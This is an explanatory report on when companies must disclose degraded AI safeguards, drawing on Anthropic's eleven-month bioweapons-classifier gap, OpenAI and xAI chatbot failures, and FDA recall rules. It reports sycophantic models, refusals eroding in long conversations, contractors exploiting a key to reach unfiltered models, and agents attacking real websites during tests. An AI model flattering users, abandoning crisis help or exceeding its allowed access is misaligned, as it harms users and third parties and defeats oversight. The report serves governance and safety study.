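# Disclosure duties when a deployed AI safeguard is known to be degraded

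## What is a degraded AI safeguard, and who might need to know about it?

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or detect harm from an AI system. Companies that release chatbots and other AI products use several, such as a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs, or a routine that offers a crisis line to a user who mentions suicide. A safeguard is degraded when it is off, broken or materially weaker than its operator has described, whether by choice or because of a fault. Disclosure duties determine whom the operator must tell, how soon, and in how much detail. They are hard to settle when the operator knows of the fault but nobody has yet been harmed.

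Makers of medical devices have had duties of this kind for decades. The duties are new for AI, and people who write about them do not yet agree on terms.

### The layers around a deployed model

A model's first protection is its training, in which developers reward it for declining dangerous requests so that the model itself refuses them. Classifiers, which are separate programs (often smaller AI models), read the user's message or the draft answer and block what they classify as harmful. Providers also log conversations and review them later. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes providers using fast classifiers to screen live traffic, slower and more expensive ones to re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic checks of pooled logs to look for failures that no live filter would catch. Access controls limit who may use a model or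 a feature at all. Human oversight gives a person a role in the process, such as approving an AI agent's plan before it acts.

None of these safeguards is reliable alone. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence, filters are very effective against accidental harm and misuse but require extra computing and fail against some attacks, while human overseers are slow and tend to trust the machine too much. Developers therefore combine safeguards, a strategy called defence-in-depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but harm gets through only where the holes line up.

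*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the risk when safeguards are layered. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m<sub>i</sub>*, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability equal to the product of all the *m<sub>i</sub>*. Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together let through one in a thousand. If one layer is removed, the remaining two let through one in a hundred, ten times as many, yet the system looks the same to everyone who uses it.

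Assuming that layers fail independently is probably too optimistic. A disguised request that fools the input classifier may well fool the output classifier too, and Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can design attacks to break each layer in turn. In general, losing a layer multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1/p, where p is the probability that the layer would have missed an attack that the others missed. Losing a layer that only caught what the others caught therefore changes nothing, but losing the only layer that caught a certain kind of request leaves no protection against it. To judge whether a broken layer matters, a company has to know how its layers fail together, which it can't learn by testing each one separately.

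### Four ways a safeguard degrades

Somebody may switch a safeguard off on purpose, sometimes for good reasons. According to Microsoft's 2024 *Content filtering* documentation, approved business customers of its service selling access to OpenAI's models could turn the filters off entirely, or set them to label harmful content without blocking it. A team that moderates abusive posts might need to do this. It becomes a problem when people downstream still believe the filter is on.

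Faults can also degrade a safeguard without anyone deciding to weaken it. A classifier can stop working because a server runs out of memory, the system reaches its usage quota, or an engineer installs a bad update.

A safeguard can also work as designed while someone knows a way around it. This matters for disclosure when a particular method works dependably against a particular safeguard and leaves it materially weaker than the company's own description. In a loose sense, there are known ways around every safeguard. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. A duty to disclose merely that safeguards can fail would therefore produce a single notice that was always true and useful to no one.

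Finally, conditions of use can weaken a safeguard, and long conversations are the best-studied example. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three publicly downloadable models, using a second copy of each to play a persistent user with a harmful goal. An automated classifier labelled 85% to 100% of replies safe at the first turn, 38% to 61% by depth 11 (counting messages from both sides), and 15% to 44% by depth 101. The classifier's labels also showed the simulated user's messages generally becoming milder, which suggests that the accumulated conversation caused much of the decline. The exact rates deserve little weight because the study used two prompts and one automated judge, but the decline appeared in every model and prompt.

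Gentler persistence can also weaken a safeguard. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at the start, but the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped doing so ranged from 0.01 to 9.94. In all five product lines tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) likewise describes boundaries in mental health dialogues as usually slipping gradually rather than in a single bad reply.

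Whether a chatbot that stops recommending help is degraded depends on what its maker has said its crisis response does, and a promise only to "offer resources" commits the maker to very little. Nepal and colleagues say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Some of the models they tested dropped the referral almost at once but kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply. They also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add.

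*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It describes a safety layer built to assess a mental health conversation as it progresses. The layer's performance did not fall significantly between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. Eighteen turns is not very long, and the absence of a significant drop does not prove stability. Still, this kind of degradation may affect trained refusals more than components built to follow the whole conversation.

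### What happens when a check does not answer

Suppose a student asks a homework chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The chatbot's software sends the question to an input classifier and waits up to half a second for a result, but the classifier is overloaded and doesn't respond in time. If the software sends the question to the model anyway, the system fails open, and the student and anyone else who writes in during the outage get answers, whatever they ask. If the software returns an error message instead, the system fails closed, which blocks dangerous requests but also reasonable ones like the student's.

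Many teams have never consciously chosen between the two. *Your guardrail is a model too* (2026), a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, explains that the choice is usually a by-product of error-handling code. A programmer who writes "log the error and continue" has built a system that fails open, perhaps without noticing. One product can do both. The documentation for Fiddler, a company that sells such checks, describes a default of blocking requests when the service is unreachable but letting them through when an internal check fails to finish.

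Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* documents a fail-open choice. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message to that effect. Microsoft advises its business customers to check for that message. This is a small disclosure duty, but the notice goes only to the business customer's software, and the person typing sees an ordinary answer.

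People usually notice when a safeguard fails closed, because users complain that the product has stopped working. A system whose safeguard fails open can run for weeks without anyone outside the company noticing, so disclosure rules matter most in that case. Failing closed is not always safer, however. For example, a support chatbot may stop replying to a suicidal user because its self-harm classifier has timed out, which leaves that user unprotected.

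### Hazard, near miss, incident, harm

Safety engineers distinguish a dangerous condition from the events it may lead to. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a loss as the harm itself, and a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that can lead to a loss in certain surroundings. A near miss is an unwanted event that causes no loss but could have done so under different conditions. An incident is an unwanted event that does cause a loss.

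In a scheme that distinguishes hazards, near misses, incidents and harms, a degraded AI safeguard is a hazard. For example, a chatbot filter that is down is a hazard even when no one is using the chatbot. If a user asks how to make a poison, gets a usable answer and then decides not to act on it, that is a near miss. If another user acts on the answer and injures someone, that is an incident, and the injury is the harm.

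Definitions of "incident" vary. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reserves the word for events that lead to actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes any "near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents too, and uses "issue" for the conditions that precede them. What a company has promised when it says it will report "all incidents" therefore depends on the definition it uses, and none of these three would clearly require it to report a broken filter that no user has yet encountered.

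Most of the evidence about AI failures probably comes from events that cause no harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. AI failures may not follow the same proportions, but if they come close, a regulator that hears only about injuries will have few cases to learn from and will receive them late.

### Two kinds of trigger

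A harm trigger requires a report only after a specified harm has occurred. An example is "Report any death or serious injury to which the system contributed." Under that rule, the operator of a companion chatbot whose crisis response has not worked for six weeks has nothing to report if no one has been hurt, or if no one has connected an injury to the chatbot. A condition trigger requires a report when a protection fails or weakens, whether or not harm has occurred. The rule "Report any failure of the crisis response that lasts more than 24 hours" would have required a report on the second day.

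Wei and Heim looked at reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while reporting of near misses tends to be voluntary. Legislators understandably like harm triggers, because a death is hard to overlook and easy to define. A condition trigger needs a threshold for how weak a safeguard can get before the operator must report it, which requires a prior statement of how strong the safeguard was meant to be. Wei and Heim warn that if the threshold is too low, the recipient will get too many reports of doubtful use. But degradations can last a long time, as one eleven-month classifier gap did, and under a pure harm trigger the operator may not have to report them at any point in that time.

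*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that other sectors already use triggers that apply before harm occurs. Assessors have begun to look for such triggers in AI incident-reporting rules. One criterion in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is whether the rules explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks.

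### When does a company "know"?

Deadlines usually run from when the company knows about the fault, which can be dated in at least three ways. Suppose a rule allows ten days. A company's dashboard shows from 1 February that its classifier has stopped receiving traffic, but nobody looks at it. On 3 March a customer complains about a strange answer and an engineer suspects a fault. On 10 March the team confirms the fault by reproducing it. If the ten days run from suspicion, the report is due on 13 March. If they run from confirmation, it is due on 20 March. If they run from when the company had facts from which it should have known, the deadline passed on 11 February, almost three weeks before anyone suspected a fault.

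If the reporting deadline runs from confirmation, companies benefit from investigating slowly, whereas a deadline that runs from suspicion produces many false alarms. European companies already face this problem when they report breaches of personal data. An expert group quoted by CIPL, a privacy think tank, complained that organisations struggle to tell when they became aware of a breach, and that some overload the authorities by reporting everything for fear of a fine. European data protection regulators use a middle standard, a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has occurred. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, a company probably cannot delay the deadline by finishing its risk assessment first. Wei and Heim suggest a phased report for severe AI incidents, with a short first notice soon after discovery and the details later, which would make the exact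 definition of awareness somewhat less important.

The "should have known" standard matters for AI because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a complaint in a support inbox does not count as knowledge, a company may not "know" that a safeguard is degraded until long after users have reported it.

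How a safeguard degraded also affects when the company knows about it. If a manager orders a filter off, the company knows immediately. If someone finds a bypass, the company typically first hears of it from an outsider and becomes more certain when staff reproduce the method. If the safeguard wears down gradually, the only sign is a test result that looks worse than the last one, and someone has to decide how large a decline counts as degradation.

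### Who could use the information

The developer makes the model, the deployer uses it in a product or service, and the user interacts with it. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer. The other parties are the regulator and the public. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single actor can see every sign of trouble, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that limited information sharing between the companies involved makes it hard to tell which risks are most likely or most serious.

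A developer that learns of a fault can repair it, restore an earlier version or restrict access until the repair is ready. A deployer knows what the product is for, so it can take steps the developer cannot. A school service, for example, might add a second filter or suspend one feature. Deployers also tend to hear about faults first, and the complaints they receive can easily fail to reach the developer. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, in which 81% had reported them to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency.

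Users who know that a safeguard is degraded can stop relying on it. For example, a parent can take a child's phone away for the evening if a chatbot's crisis response is down. A regulator can compare reports from several companies, notice when the same component has failed in all of them, and check that it has been repaired. The public includes researchers and journalists who can test a company's claims, but also people who would exploit a disabled filter.

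That last group is the reason to distinguish safeguards by whom they protect. A user-protecting safeguard mainly protects the person using the system. The standard example is the response to signs of suicidal intent. A third-party-protecting safeguard mainly protects other people from what a user might do, as does a classifier that blocks help with creating biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened protections on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone create such weapons.

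Telling users that a crisis response has failed warns the people at risk, but telling them that a bioweapons classifier has failed alerts everyone it was meant to stop, while the potential victims can do almost nothing with the warning. Wei and Heim similarly call sharing safety hazards critical to learning, but consider it risky to share security vulnerabilities and perhaps misuse. Some safeguards protect against both kinds of risk. A filter on questions about lethal doses protects a user in despair and also the relative whom another user means to poison, so a notice that helps one may endanger the other.

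## What have AI companies said when their safeguards were off or broken?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned in 2026 that a bioweapons classifier had not been running on part of its traffic for eleven months. The company described the fault in its *Risk Report* (14 August 2026), an assessment of the catastrophic risks its models might pose. No outsider had noticed the gap and Anthropic found no sign of harm, so it could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, have also explained safeguard failures, but mostly ones the public had already seen.

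### Eleven months without a biological filter

In May 2025 Anthropic began to deploy models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons during a conversation. It also uses contractors from outside firms to talk to its models and rate the answers, on human feedback platforms separate from its customer products. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through those platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

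The cause was a flag, a setting attached to a request that controls how the software treats it. Anthropic had intended this flag for internal use only. It turned off blocking and also stopped the software from logging conversations that the classifiers would have marked as suspicious. If only blocking had been off, reviewers could still have seen the marked conversations later. Without the logs, the review team received nothing, and an empty queue could also have meant that nobody was misbehaving. Anyone who wanted to find a dangerous conversation had to go back to the raw transcripts.

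The live filter and the later review were meant to be separate layers, but a single setting removed both. Multiplying their miss rates would therefore have badly understated the risk.

Customers kept their protection because their traffic did not pass through these platforms. Contractors did have unfiltered access, and a malicious one might have learned how to attack members of the public. Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker the company worries about. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example in red-teaming, where people try to provoke harmful answers to find weaknesses.

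### Searching the old conversations

After the discovery, Anthropic prompted a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes.

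This is decent evidence about the ordinary contractors but weaker evidence about the red-teamers, the group in which Anthropic thought an attacker could have hidden. Staff read 30 of about 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If one transcript had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had an 8% chance of including it. With five malicious transcripts, the chance of including at least one would have been only about one in three. Even reading them all might not have settled the matter, since a red-teamer's job is to ask for harmful things.

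Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading, explains Anthropic's reasoning that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes that premise, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, in which case a single good answer could matter a great deal. If that is right, the short conversations are less reassuring than Anthropic suggests, and its conclusion depends more on the transcript search.

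### Why Anthropic changed its February rating

Anthropic published an earlier assessment, its *Risk Report* (February 2026), while the classifiers were still off. The report rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use Anthropic's models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it listed in support of that rating included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of any user exempt from them. But tens of thousands of people were exempt without any vetting by Anthropic.

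The August report raises the February rating to "low". Anthropic writes that its earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company doesn't believe the contractors did anything terrible, but The Next Web reports that it is concerned that one unnoticed gap makes others more likely. It seems right to me for the rating to reflect that concern, because the search of old transcripts could resolve concerns about this gap but not about any that Anthropic has yet to find.

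The reason for the label change is more informative than the change itself because, as thezvi points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" don't seem to be strictly defined.

The same platforms had a second failure. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a handful of vendor workers who had exploited a software weakness to get an API key, a password that lets software call a model directly. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Anthropic says nobody took the models' underlying parameters or reached customer data.

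Anthropic told the public about both failures on 14 August, about four months after fixing them. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is mentions an earlier notice to anyone outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) did not mention the classifiers. It led with an unreleased model and a higher rating for the risk that AI systems will act against their makers' intentions.

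### The promise behind the disclosure

Anthropic published the account under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on its policy page on 2 December. The company commits either to keep its practice in line with the protections described in its Risk Reports or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations (generally via subsequent Risk Reports)". Each report must also review noteworthy cases since the last one in which protections departed from their description, even temporarily, and explain what they meant for the level of risk.

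Anthropic's promise has a condition trigger, so it applies because of the safeguard's condition, even if nobody has been hurt. It also covers faults that Anthropic has already repaired. The baseline is clear because the safeguard is compared with the company's own previous description of it, which avoids much of the difficulty of deciding how weak a safeguard must be before the promise applies.

The promise has two weaknesses, however. Anthropic decides which deviations are "noteworthy", and disclosure is slow. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one covers events up to a cutoff no more than 30 days before publication. The August report's cutoff was 15 July. If an engineer had found another disabled classifier on 16 July, Anthropic could have left it out of that report and published the next one six months later, in mid-February 2027. The public would have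 waited seven months without any breach of the policy. Anthropic may include later events, and did so in August with a fault in the filtering of its training data.

Other parts of the policy set shorter deadlines. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadline for the loss of a safeguard on a model already in use, even though either event can make the company's last published assessment wrong.

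GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy tied required protections to capability levels, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 still contains a plan to maintain the biological classifiers, but relies much more on telling people what the company is doing. Reports of deviations therefore matter more now, because outsiders have fewer fixed requirements to judge the company against.

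### Redactions and breaches

Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting intellectual property or privacy, and withholding information that someone could exploit to cause harm. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

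These rules had visible effects in August. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That is easy to defend because the weaknesses still existed. It is harder to defend the company's complete redaction of one incident. Anthropic had given its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to check a draft for omissions. In its review, which Anthropic published, Mythos 5 wrote that the incident was among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave and that an abstract version could have been included. The review is not independent, since Anthropic made the model, but it went against Anthropic's interest.

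An outside reviewer could check such decisions. The policy requires outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses Anthropic's capability threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request a review in other cases, but it had not done so for the August report.

A separate rule covers breaches of the policy itself. Staff can report suspected noncompliance, anonymously or not, and Anthropic promises to investigate. If it substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it only "may provide public notice". A broken safeguard may not even count as noncompliance, because the policy allows the company to depart from its description as long as it reports noteworthy departures. The public therefore has a firmer promise of hearing about an accidental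 outage than about a confirmed breach of the policy.

### Do OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise the same?

The nearest equivalents are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing test results and information about safeguards when it releases a major model that crosses its "High" capability threshold. It also promises to investigate reports of noncompliance and take corrective action. If it lowers its requirements because a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable protection, it says it will publicly acknowledge the change. That commitment would not cover an accidental weakening, such as a flag that someone set wrongly, because it applies only to deliberate changes made for that reason.

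The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the company aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities if it concludes that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A failed classifier could conceivably create such a risk, but the wording concerns the overall danger from a model. Anthropic judged its own outage very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, so a similar outage would probably not meet this threshold.

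Neither of those 2025 versions contains a general promise to report when a safeguard stops matching its published description. Companies revise these frameworks often, so later versions may differ. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### Failures that users saw first

Faults in consumer chatbots tend to become public much sooner, because users can post what they encounter. OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users quickly noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. On 27 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on X and promised fixes. The next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

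*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explained that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the formal tests and a small user trial looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI treated the matter as a safety problem because the model could validate doubts, fuel anger or encourage impulsive acts. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. The explanation was candid about a bad decision, but it came after millions of people had been able to see the fault.

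In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. That same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT.

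OpenAI said it had learned of this weakness "over time" and gave no date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it knew before telling users. It also reported no fix, though it promised to keep strengthening the safeguards. Later experiments, such as those by Salmani and Lewis, make the admission credible. A parent who read it in August could have used it in March, and such a general statement would have given little help to anyone trying to exploit the product.

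xAI has had several failures on X, the social network where Grok answers users in public. On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's standing instructions and had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish those instructions, add checks on changes and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

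Less than two months later, Grok produced antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler. xAI acknowledged the posts on 8 July and disabled the bot's replies that day. In an apology on 12 July, it traced the posts to an update made late on 7 July to software around the model. The update had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, and these led the bot to echo users' extremist posts. The monitoring xAI promised in May evidently did not stop the fault before the public saw it, which is a reason to follow up on promises of repair.

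In the third case, users began using Grok in late December 2025 to edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in little clothing. On 2 January 2026 Grok's account posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards" and that fixes were under way. A notice needs to come from someone accountable, but that account posts text generated by the chatbot, so it was unclear whether anybody at xAI had approved the admission. xAI replied to journalists with an automated message attacking the press. Until 14 January, when X announced technical restrictions on editing images of real people into revealing clothing, the public had little evidence beyond the chatbot's post that the company knew what was wrong.

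### How much depends on the company's choice?

There is a good case that voluntary disclosure works. thezvi doubted the value of Risk Reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to. The company corrected its published rating, and says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps.

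One company's disclosure appears to have helped another find a problem in its own systems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing records of its model evaluations and found similar incidents, in which its models had attacked real websites during tests. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded its monitoring of internal use and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

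The same events support a less generous reading. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest of these incidents occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. It argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. A company can't disclose incidents it hasn't noticed, and promising to be candid doesn't ensure that it looks for them.

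Outsiders also see only the failures that a company chooses to publish, and these can be mild. thezvi's favourable verdict assumes, as he acknowledges, that Anthropic is not silently omitting the worst ones. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) voluntarily listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy, including finishing evaluations three days late, and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the permitted interval from three months to six. That may have been sensible, but Anthropic itself had written the rule, found the breach, judged its importance and relaxed the rule.

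The August report is stronger evidence of good faith, because the classifier gap was embarrassing and hard for anyone else to discover, but it is only one report from one company. In the cases below, the speed of disclosure followed the fault's visibility much more closely than its potential danger. Companies acknowledged a chatbot's public misbehaviour within days, when they could hardly have stayed silent, but the public did not learn about the hidden classifier gap for 15 months, including about four months after it was repaired.

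| Fault | Began | Discovered | Repaired | First public statement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: biological classifiers off for contractors | May 2025 | No separate date given | April 2026 | 14 August 2026, Risk Report | About 15 months from start, 4 from repair |
| Anthropic: contractors' use of an API key | Several weeks before containment | April 2026, outside tip | April 2026, same day | 14 August 2026, Risk Report | About 4 months from discovery |
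| OpenAI: sycophantic GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 28–29 April | 27 April, post on X; full account 2 May | About 2 days from full release |
| OpenAI: weaker safeguards in long conversations | No date given | "Over time" | Work continuing at the time of the statement | 26 August 2025, company post | Cannot be calculated |
| xAI: unauthorised change to Grok's instructions | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | By 15 May | 15 May, post on X | 1 day from start |
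| xAI: extremist Grok posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | Replies disabled 8 July | 8 July, post on X; full account 12 July | Under 1 day from start, 4 days to full account |
| xAI: sexualised Grok images | Late December 2025 | By early January 2026 | Restrictions announced 14 January | 2 January, chatbot-generated post; X statement on restrictions 14 January | About 1 week to first post, 3 weeks to restrictions |

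## How do medical device rules grade a fault and warn the people using the device?

Medical device companies have less freedom than AI companies to decide whether to disclose a hidden fault. In both the United States and the European Union, a manufacturer that corrects a device because it could seriously injure someone must report the correction to a regulator, even if the fault has not hurt anyone yet. American officials then put the case in one of three classes based on how much harm the product could do. The EU has no such classes, but it sets shorter reporting deadlines for more serious incidents.

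Manufacturers start almost all of these cases themselves. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees their recalls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that oversight in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). The report covers 3,934 recalls begun in the five fiscal years to September 2024. Manufacturers found the problem in 96% of them, and the FDA found it in nearly all the rest.

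### A recall may be only a warning

*Subpart A—General Provisions*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers illegal and would otherwise take legal action over. A correction can be a repair, an adjustment, a new label or an inspection, so a company can recall a device without taking it back, for example by sending a software update or new instructions. GAO points out that recalling an insulin pump may mean correcting the software that calculates doses.

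A warning sometimes proves too weak a remedy. In 2022 the FDA wrote to healthcare providers about reports that a silicone endotracheal tube, which carries air to a patient's lungs during surgery, was failing to ventilate patients properly. Two days later the manufacturer sent customers a safety notice with steps to take if the airway became blocked. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, but the tube stayed in use. In July 2024, after 77 complaints over four years, some of them involving brain injury or death, the company told customers to stop using it.

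### How the FDA grades the hazard

A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the health hazard of each product that a firm is recalling or may recall. FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* reproduces the six factors that the committee must consider. The committee considers whether the product has already caused disease or injury, whether existing conditions could expose people to the hazard, and how dangerous the hazard is to particular groups, such as children or surgical patients. It also assesses how serious the hazard is, how likely it is to occur, and its immediate and long-term consequences. Only the first factor depends on past harm, so the FDA can give its most serious grade to a device that has never hurt anyone.

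If a new defect is essentially the same as one the FDA has already graded, officials may reuse the earlier evaluation. They then assign one of three classes.

| Recall class | Test | Recalls, fiscal years 2020–2024 | Must the firm report its action to the FDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | There is a reasonable probability that using the product, or exposure to it, will cause serious harm to health or death | 350 (9%) | Yes |
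| II | The product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote | 3,468 (88%) | Yes |
| III | The product is not likely to harm anyone's health | 116 (3%) | No, but it must keep a record |

GAO gives an example of each. Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart were a Class I recall. Replacement knees and hips in defective bags, which exposed the parts to oxidation and could make them wear out early, were Class II. A breathing circuit whose packaging showed the date of manufacture as the expiry date was Class III. (The FDA also sorts devices themselves into Classes I to III, but in that scheme Class III is the riskiest.)

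Class II covers both a mild injury that may well happen and a death that almost certainly won't. The regulations don't define "reasonable probability" or "remote" numerically, and a chance of death between the two has no obvious class. Since 88% of recalls fall into Class II, the class doesn't much help a hospital with many notices decide which to deal with first.

The FDA does not publish the reasons for its classifications, although they would help. Two trade associations and a provider organisation complained to GAO about this. FDA officials replied that they will discuss a classification with the manufacturer, which is of little use to a patient.

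### Choosing whom to warn

Each recall needs a strategy, which the manufacturer normally writes and the FDA reviews. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, the strategy must account for the hazard evaluation, how easily people can identify the product, how obvious the fault is to users, how much of the product remains unused, and whether essential products will stay available.

When a company asks how obvious the fault is, it has to consider users who cannot see the fault themselves and so depend on the notice. The last factor can justify leaving a faulty device in service. For example, a hospital with only one model of ventilator may be better off using it carefully than having no ventilators.

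The strategy then sets the depth of the recall, or how far down the distribution chain the warning must go. The warning may stop at wholesalers, continue to retailers, or reach consumers and other users. The strategy also covers whether to issue a public warning, either in the general news media or in specialised outlets for groups such as physicians. The FDA reserves public warnings for urgent cases in which other ways of preventing use seem inadequate. An ordinary recall therefore consists mostly of messages to known customers, although the FDA also lists recalls in a weekly public report.

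FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains what those messages should contain. The company should identify the exact product, explain the hazard concisely, give specific instructions and provide an easy way to reply. It should leave out promotional material and irrelevant qualifications. Customers who passed the product on should pass on the warning too.

Finally, the strategy specifies effectiveness checks, in which the company contacts recipients to find out whether they got the notice and acted on it. The checks have five levels. The company contacts every recipient at Level A, between 10% and 100% of them at Level B, 10% at Level C, 2% at Level D and none at Level E.

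### Ten working days from the start of the repair

Under a separate regulation, Part 806 (*Reports of corrections and removals* in the eCFR), a manufacturer or importer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must send the FDA a written report within 10 working days of starting. The FDA defines "risk to health" using the tests for Class I and II recalls, so even a remote chance of serious harm counts.

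The report must describe what went wrong, what the company is doing about it and any injuries. It must also give the number of devices affected and the name and address of everyone who received one. If some of this is not ready, the company must explain why and say when it will send the rest. The company does not have to admit that the device caused a death or serious injury, so its lawyers have one less reason to delay.

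The deadline is weak because it runs from the start of the repair, not from the discovery of the fault. If a company discovers a dangerous fault on 1 March 2026 and begins to correct it on 1 May, its Part 806 report is due on 15 May, 75 days after the discovery. The FDA also requires a firm to notify it immediately when the firm acts because it believes a product breaks the law, but that duty also depends on the firm acting. A separate duty to report certain malfunctions partly makes up for this. Even so, a rule like Part 806 would have brought Anthropic's classifier gap to a regulator within weeks of the repair in April.

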